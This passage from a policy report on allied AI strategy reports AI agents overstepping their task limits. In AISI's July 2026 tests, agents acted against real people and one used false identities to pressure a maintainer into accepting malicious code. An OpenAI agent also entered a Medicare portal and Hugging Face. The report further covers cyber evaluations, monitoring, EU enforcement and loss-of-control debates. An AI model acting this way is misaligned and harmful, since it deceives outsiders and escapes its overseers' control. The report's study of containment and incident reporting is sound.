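AISI then received a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

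With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so the rise from three to six could be partly luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement. An evaluator that tests a model only once, before release, could miss such an improvement, so allies should ask for access to later versions too.

Neither range had active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the agent for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. AISI is also running out of hard tests. In a separate set, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the set can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

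### The July runs on the live internet

In July 2026 AISI compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs in total. It switched off the developers' classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of the runs an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations, taking 19 such actions in all.

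| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

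Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21 percent of its runs, but the behaviour probably starts independently less often than that. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

The test design also contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not know whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

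AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all runs within an hour. AISI admits that it accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. It is now restricting that access and adding live monitoring, and it plans an independent review with METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

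The incident supports the case for outside testing, because AISI found and published behaviour it had not expected from either model. It also shows that testers can cause incidents themselves. An ally that sets up its own institute needs containment at least as good as a developer's, and a plan for notifying people affected by its tests. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing, and contacted others affected.

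AISI cannot delay a release on the basis of its findings. It can warn ministers, advise companies on defence and publish what it learns.

### The international network of institutes

AISI also coordinates a network of similar bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already dropped from the names of their own institutes.

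The United States remains a member of the international network on AI measurement and evaluation through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent agency, published the network's agreed practices for automated tests in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network's first full guidance document also builds on an American one. The United States has therefore stayed involved in the technical work despite its scepticism of international rules.

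Members ran three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025. The last tested AI agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The United States was not among the nine members that took part. The aim was to compare methods, since two institutes can get different results from the same model if they give it different tools or amounts of computing power.

The network's most recent known meeting was in Seoul in July 2026, where it completed the guidance document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep records. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass safeguards.

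Common methods make it easier for Canada to rely on a British test. But the network has no power over developers, and its published guidance gives members no right to see one another's confidential results. Some members have made bilateral agreements for this purpose. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share information on frontier capabilities, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Britain and Canada renewed a similar partnership in October, and The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that they will share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels.

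### What the EU can do since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it does not need a developer's agreement to do so. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission is reviewing this threshold, according to its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

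Providers of these models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They must also report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026) writes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not.

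Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the steps open to the AI Office:

1. It can require documents and information under Article 91.
2. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. It can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

The Commission can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. A provider can incur these fines by breaking the main rules, ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer to one.

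The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.) More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Some requests covered copyright and training data, and others security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine.

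In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the EU AI Office's information requests. During tests that summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

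The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet fined a model provider or restricted a model under these powers.

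### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that an unreleased model that escapes from a test in California is outside EU law, even if it attacks a server in Paris.

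The Commission has two plausible replies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches the open internet is arguably in those conditions, though its developer did not intend it to be. The Commission also treats a model's development as one life cycle that begins with its main training run, so duties to manage systemic risk can start before release. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation before release among the new powers, but no court has ruled on the extent of that power.

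If the company's reading is right, the Act has a serious gap, because the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during testing. The Commission could still ask about versions on sale in Europe, but a developer would be less accountable during the months when a new model is least understood.

The AI Office also has limited capacity. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 people work in the office's safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Uuk describes an open letter that warns that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' declarations about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

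### Do EU rules shape American development?

Many European politicians hope that EU rules will also shape the models American companies offer outside the EU. The EU is too large a market to abandon, and developing one model under the strictest rules costs less than developing two, so a company may apply European requirements everywhere.

The releases that companies held back in 2026 give this argument little support. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview four months before the Commission had any enforcement powers, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. The companies had also published their own safety frameworks before the EU wrote its code of practice, and the code drew on those frameworks.

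Market access gives the EU less leverage when a company is not trying to sell. While the EU was waiting for Mythos in the spring, a Commission spokesperson could only promise to secure access "if needed" once the new powers took effect in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The EU's strongest sanction, taking an American model off the market, would also hurt Europe, because European companies could lose the same tools they lost in June.

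American trade pressure makes the Commission's choice harder. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The pressure had not stopped the Commission from imposing that fine. The lack of fines under the AI Act is weak evidence of intimidation, because four months is a short time for an investigation.

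The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The Atlantic Council sees such changes as moves toward the American approach. But European governments had their own economic reasons for the delay and left the rules for frontier models in place, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) shows.

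The best evidence of European influence concerns reporting. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies also disclosed the incidents publicly, so they gave up little by briefing the Commission early. EU rules probably affect what American developers document and whom they tell, but there is not yet good evidence that the rules affect which models the developers train or when they release them.

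### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, at least 72 days later.

Australia received no early warning, although it had most of the connections that an ally can have. It belongs to the Five Eyes and AUKUS, its safety institute is in the international network, and it had signed the agreement with Britain on 25 May. These connections are between governments, but the developer, which has the agent's records, is usually the first able to recognise such an incident. Ordinary data-breach laws often have a similar weakness, because they require a report from the organisation that holds the data, which may not have noticed anything.

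A duty to notify would have required OpenAI to tell Australia within a fixed time of learning about the access. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If OpenAI had noticed the access in June, a five-day limit would have meant Australia heard by 5 July, more than two months earlier than it did.

Australia could have used those months to close the route the agent took, save server logs before they expired, and find out which files the agent had opened. If the files held personal data, it could have warned the people concerned. It could also have alerted allies with similar portals. Britain's institute, which was about to give agents open internet access, might have reconsidered its test.

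If OpenAI found the access only in early September, however, the same duty to notify would have changed almost nothing. A company can also benefit from not looking for incidents if its deadline starts only when it learns of one. Companies should therefore also have to monitor agents while they run and search old records when one agent misbehaves. AISI's incident shows that this is feasible but doesn't happen automatically. AISI caught the July activity after three days through general security monitoring, and later searched all 122 runs.

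The duty would also have to specify whom the developer must tell. A report to the European Commission would not necessarily have reached the Australian government, because the AI Act protects confidential information and allows the Commission to share it with foreign regulators only under suitable agreements. A treaty in which the United States promised to warn its allies would have helped only if the US government had known about the incident. The simplest rule is for the developer to tell the cyber agency of the country whose systems its agent entered, and for that agency to decide which allies to warn.

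Developers reasonably object that early reports are often wrong, that a leaked report could reveal an unfixed weakness, and that agents probe so many websites that agencies could be overwhelmed by trivial notices. Allies could meet most of these concerns by requiring a short confidential report first and a full one later, and by limiting the reporting duty to cases in which an agent gets past an access control or tries to deceive someone.

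Even a medium-sized ally could probably impose such a rule on companies that sell in its market. A developer might leave Australia if it had to redesign a model to stay, but it would be very unlikely to leave because it had to email a cyber agency.

### Promises from Paris and Washington

Governments and companies have so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron announced the Paris Call for AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that signatories agreed to strengthen early warnings and reporting of serious incidents, including loss of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to have ways to shut the models down.

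France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the call, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The leaders of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries are not among the signatories. Australia is not listed as a signatory or a participant. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement includes no timetable or sanctions. The call would still help in a case like Medicare if OpenAI treated it as a promise to warn any affected government. An ally could ask the company to confirm that in writing.

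The White House Accord on Super Intelligence offers foreign governments less. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

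Allied governments are not parties to the accord, and none of its reported commitments requires companies to warn them, give them access for testing or show them an audit. They may benefit indirectly, because an auditor who finds weak controls over agents in San Francisco also protects a portal in Canberra. A company that ignored the accord would also risk angering the White House, but that protects allies only while the White House cares about the same failures as they do. An ally that wants firmer assurance could require companies to share the auditor's findings, or at least a confidential summary, as a condition of its government contracts.

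## Whether allies should support, slow or set conditions on a US-led race

Testing and reporting rules can make an existing model safer, but they have little effect on how soon companies build the next one. Allies have more influence over that pace through other kinds of support. American companies can build faster when allied factories deliver parts on time, allied governments approve data centres, allied funds invest and allied diplomats support American positions. Each ally has to decide how to use this influence.

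The choice is hard mainly because of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and experts disagree about when someone will. Some people most fear that China will get it first, while others fear that nobody will be able to control it, because researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

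| Position | What allies would do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Help the democracies win | Supply the United States freely and keep chip technology from China | A lead is decisive, and China would not slow down if others did |
| Sell their support | Help in return for access and security | Washington needs the help enough to pay for it |
| Slow the race | Press for a slower pace or a ban on superintelligence | Losing control is a greater danger than losing the race, and allies can influence the pace |
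| Keep a China option | Work with Beijing, or be ready to | China would be a tolerable partner |

### Helping the democracies stay ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related case that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called for an "entente" of democracies. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

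1. AI will increasingly do AI research itself, so a lead of months could grow into a very large one.
2. A state with such a lead could overpower its rivals.
3. China's government would use that power to spread or entrench authoritarian rule, and it would not slow down because others did.
4. Democracies should therefore pool their supply chains, build quickly and keep advanced chips from China.

Amodei wanted the entente to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Aschenbrenner added the safety argument that a country with a two-year lead can spend six months making its systems safe, which is impossible with a lead of two weeks.

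Allies already belong to the coalition, so this position requires little new from them. But they would give their help first and rely on American goodwill afterwards. The magazine Current Affairs criticises Amodei for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American government that the magazine considers dangerous. Whether or not that criticism is fair, relying on American goodwill is difficult for Denmark, a NATO member whose territory of Greenland President Trump has tried to take over.

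The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary even to American security interests, because the winner of the race would have a system that nobody knows how to control.

Amodei has changed his emphasis. In January 2026 he wrote that democracies must move fast, though carefully, to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to slow down, but still insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures to stop rivals from stealing models or training their own on a better model's answers.

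### Selling support for access

Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, after which the United States might produce, for example, 99 percent of the world's output. It therefore advises allies to help the United States against China, but only in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology.

Access to US AI might be enough to keep allies prosperous. AI creates value only in combination with factories, physical labour, expertise and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If competition stops AI companies from keeping most of the gains, much of the money will go to countries that own these other inputs. But robots could replace much of the labour, and a company with a large lead could charge enough to keep most of the gains.

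Besides bargaining over chips, Forethought suggests that allies host secure data centres, use frontier models so widely that cutting off their access would hurt the developers, and buy large stakes in AI companies once those companies go public. Norway's state fund already owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. A stake of that size gives a government votes and a chance to be heard, but not the power to stop the Commerce Department from restricting exports.

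Allies do little to slow the race by trading their support for benefits. An ally that supplies chips in exchange for access to American models still helps American companies build faster, and it gains more from the deal as the models improve. Forethought wants middle powers to demand a pause if the United States comes close to total dominance, but by its own account they would have less leverage then than they have now.

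### Pressing for a slower pace or a ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous research, but people could still use existing AI.

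MIRI argues that superintelligence built by unsafe methods could kill everyone, so its development in any country threatens all the others. MIRI's *Summary* warns that a government that recognised this might attack a rival's project. The treaty offers governments alternatives to war, including verification, a procedure for disputes, sanctions, and an orderly way to withdraw.

A common objection is that a country outside the treaty could keep developing advanced AI. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter such a project without worldwide membership. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold much of that control, so the plan depends on them even though two larger powers would lead it. When the proposal appeared in a conference volume in July 2026, Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for it did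 not exist.

Other campaigners have designed an agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members accounted for 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would stop exporting AI hardware to non-members and importing AI services from them. If a non-member pursued dangerous research, members would jointly impose penalties, rising from sanctions to full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right to self-defence.

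America's allies in Europe, Canada and the Indo-Pacific produce well over 20 percent of the world's output but have only about an eighth of its population, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join. Washington could also pressure members one at a time, for example by offering South Korea lower tariffs for leaving. Members would have to give up American frontier models immediately, and the halt they sought in return might never happen.

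### Working with China

Allies can talk to Beijing about AI safety without buying Chinese models or selling China chipmaking machines. Franklin (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the rift between Washington and its allies has made such talks more promising. China used to have good reason to see Britain, an AUKUS member, as part of an American effort against it. European governments may now have more room to discuss incident response and early warning signs with Chinese officials. China created an association for international AI safety work in February 2025 and later published an action plan that favours cooperation through the UN.

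Franklin hopes that Chinese agreement to basic safeguards would strengthen American companies and politicians who want the same, and admits that much of the argument relies on hope. But allies would lose little from these talks, and they would learn something about Chinese intentions even if the talks failed.

Forethought's suggestion that allies be ready to turn to China if Washington denies them access is much riskier. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that a middle power with enough money can buy from both superpowers if they treat AI like oil and compete to sell it. But if they treat it as a weapon, they will share their best systems only with countries that are both useful and trustworthy, and a middle power will have to choose a patron. In that case, threatening to turn to China could make an ally look less trustworthy when its access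 depends on Washington's trust.

Washington has sent mixed signals. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in December 2026 that the United States was not forcing countries in the region into an "existential choice" between it and China (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Allies can apparently trade and talk with China, but they have much less freedom over chips, the technology that matters most in an AI race.

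China would also be an unreliable alternative. Its best models trail the American ones, and Beijing cuts off supplies too. In November it had suspended but not ended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Japan and South Korea would also be moving closer to the power that their American alliances partly exist to deter. For most allies, it makes sense to limit AI cooperation with China to safety talks and perhaps using some downloaded models for non-sensitive work.

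### Would a lead be decisive?

People who want to win the race have to explain what the winner gets. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks why a slightly better model should matter more than factories, energy, minerals and alliances.

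Nuclear weapons could make it harder for a lead in AI to be decisive. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, the political scientist James Fearon concludes that even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. To disarm the rival, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all its nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it could never fully test. The defender could make this harder by using decoys, random movements and systems with no outside connection.

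A lead in AI could still do great damage even if it didn't make conquest possible. Mythos showed that a few months' advantage matters in cyber operations. Fearon himself worries that advanced AI could help small groups make biological weapons. If AI takes over most AI research, the leader's advantage could keep growing, which would make past experience with other technologies a poor guide. Amodei wrote in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development, though companies still depend on human researchers.

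An American victory also might not end the race. Franklin thinks China would have no reason to stop and might take greater risks to catch up. Allies would still face the danger of an uncontrolled Chinese AI system, unless the United States used its lead to prevent one by force.

### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, accepts that a lead could be decisive but does not recommend racing for one. It argues that if superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, rivals will sabotage that state's project before it succeeds. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Since every state can expect this, none gains from trying for a monopoly. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",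 after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

The theory gives allies that host American data centres a reason for caution. If an American company trained its most advanced model in Norway or Australia, a rival planning sabotage would have to consider attacking a site there. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres have shown that these sites are vulnerable.

Deterrence of this kind requires governments to know roughly how close their rivals are. Satellite images can show a missile silo but not the progress of a model inside a data centre. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly believed a rival was about to succeed could attack, while one that underestimated its rival might do nothing. Covert sabotage is also hard to trace, which weakens any threat to retaliate against it.

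*The Coalition*, an essay from MIRI, raises a different objection, that some governments and companies may be so convinced they can win unlimited power that no threat will stop them. MIRI concludes that a coalition would have to make unsafe development impossible. The objection is a serious problem for deterrence, but it also applies to a treaty, because the same people would refuse to sign.

In the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how speed affects stability. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows who is ahead, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments neglect safety. The events of summer 2026 fit Brundage's account better, since leading developers failed to contain their own agents during tests. There was also little of the openness that Kreps's argument requires.

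### The calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei attributed his change of mind in September to how quickly AI was helping to build its successors and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, and linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies.

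His plan begins with "embedded evaluators", outside experts with almost the same access as employees, who would check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this alone. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

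Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow down and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

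Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that these companies should regulate themselves. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could benefit from limits that kept its rivals behind. This conflict of interest is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but it does not show that the risk is small.

Trump refused to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins." At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A few days later, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling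 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It instead proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic still pushes others to race by trying to lead, and that its safety standards remain far too low.

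The heads of the leading American companies failed to change Trump's mind, so allied leaders are unlikely to do so by asking. They have more influence over the companies than over him. Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and allied governments could make this a condition of approving a large data centre or signing a contract. A company would accept embedded evaluators more easily than a delay to its next model, and two companies have already promised to have them. American policy may also change, and Franklin thinks a later administration might join safety rules that most other countries had already accepted.

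### What China has agreed to

Nobody can yet say with confidence whether China would match an American slowdown. Amodei wants Beijing to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps advanced chips from it, so China would be slowing down while already behind. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called this an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The newspaper's hostility shows that China dislikes these terms, but we can't tell from it how China would respond to better ones.

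American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued these talks mainly as a source of information about China's progress and weaknesses.

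Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected an exchange of methods for testing models before release. He also expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

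Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no such agreement in any written statement. In the Chinese account, Xi only called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

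TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how their understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. As far as is publicly known, the two countries did not hold a separate session of the dialogue, and they published no agreed testing methods.

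These talks suggest that China will accept limits that do not affect its position in the race, but they provide almost no evidence that it would train its models more slowly.

Allies are not part of the US-China dialogue, although its results could affect them directly. The United States and China have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, while Australia got no early warning about its Medicare portal. Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, France and the other signatories of the Paris Call had asked for better early warnings. They could now ask the United States to promise its allies at least the same alerts it has promised China.

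### Weighing loss of control against a Chinese lead

Slowing American AI could make losing control of it less likely but Chinese dominance more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-year slowdown would cut the first risk from 10 to 7 percent but raise the second from 15 to 25 percent. Because the second risk would rise by 10 percentage points while the first fell by 3, the slowdown would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than about 3.3 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

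If China slowed down too, the chance of Chinese dominance might rise only from 15 to 16 percent. Slowing down would then be worthwhile even if losing control of AI were only somewhat more than a third as bad as Chinese dominance. Chinese participation makes a tenfold difference in this example, so allies that want a slower race should put much of their effort into getting China to take part.

The American lead is too short for the US to slow down alone for long. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but recent estimates put the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, only 4 to 7 months behind. The lead might last longer than that in a slowdown, because developers who learn from American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly, and export controls might widen the gap. But neither effect is certain to offset a year's delay.

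Allies have different stakes in the race from the United States, and many should be more willing to accept some risk of a Chinese lead in return for safety. If the United States lost, it would lose its own dominance, while an ally would exchange American dominance for Chinese dominance. That would be a disaster for Japan or Taiwan but perhaps a smaller change for a distant country that already distrusts Washington. A system that escaped human control, however, could harm all of them equally.

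Allies' limited influence does not change which direction they should push in. If they could slow American AI by only a tenth as much, both changes in the example would shrink to a tenth and the ratio would stay at 3.3. But the harm from a quarrel with Washington would not shrink, so a weak ally should prefer measures that carry little risk of harm to itself over a trade war.

On current evidence, most allies should keep supplying the United States, but make new sites, money and diplomatic support conditional on evaluators inside the AI companies, incident warnings and access terms. They should also publicly support any slowdown that China would join. Withdrawing support to force a halt would be risky while China has promised nothing. The case for withdrawal would become much stronger if the evaluators found that the companies' safety work could not keep up.

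### Could warning allied governments speed up the race?

Any plan for allied influence requires governments to take superintelligence seriously. Forethought wants to persuade them to do so, but concedes that this "could shorten timelines", meaning superintelligence might arrive sooner. A frightened government might pay for its own frontier project or compete for American favour by approving more data centres. If ten allies each offered cheap power and land in return for access, American companies could expand faster, and none of the ten would gain much over the others.

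International AI summits give this worry some support. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, governments concentrated on the dangers of frontier models. By the Paris summit in February 2025, critics were complaining of "boosterism", according to Franklin. Officials seem to have responded to claims that AI might transform the world by deciding that their countries needed more of it.

Staying silent about superintelligence would now do little to keep allied governments from pursuing it. The American president calls the technology "super intelligence" in official texts, and the companies that build it have publicly asked for a slowdown. Allied governments will hear about it anyway, most often from companies that want to sell them something. If they hear only that it brings wealth and military power, they will probably try to get it faster.

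People who brief these governments can influence what they conclude about the race. A minister who learns only that the United States might produce 99 percent of the world's output has a reason to join it. Seeing the logs of the July attack on Hugging Face as well would give the minister a reason to ask what the next data centre will run and who will monitor it.

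## How the United States and its allies could make AI commitments that hold

Allies want American promises about frontier AI, such as continued access and notice before a cut-off, and they need a reason to believe those promises. A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the party making it either cannot break it or would be harmed by breaking it.

Timing makes American promises hard to rely on. Allies provide machines, sites and diplomatic support now, but most of the benefits they want in return lie years ahead, when the United States may need its allies less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that allied supplies are worth 5 units to Washington every quarter. Cutting allies off from frontier models would gain Washington 20 units once, but allies would then stop the supplies. If Washington expects to need the supplies for eight more quarters, it would lose 40 units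 by breaking its promise, so it keeps it. Once it needs them for only three more quarters, it would lose 15 units and gain 20, leaving it 5 units better off if it breaks the promise. To hold at that point, an agreement must expose Washington to more than 5 units of additional loss or remove its ability to break the promise.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

Britain had this problem in the Second World War. Its atomic bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, began in 1941 and the American project began in 1942, according to the International Churchill Society (2023). But the Americans had far more money and industry. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Prime Minister Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was a dwindling asset. Within months, American officials restricted the exchange of information with Britain.

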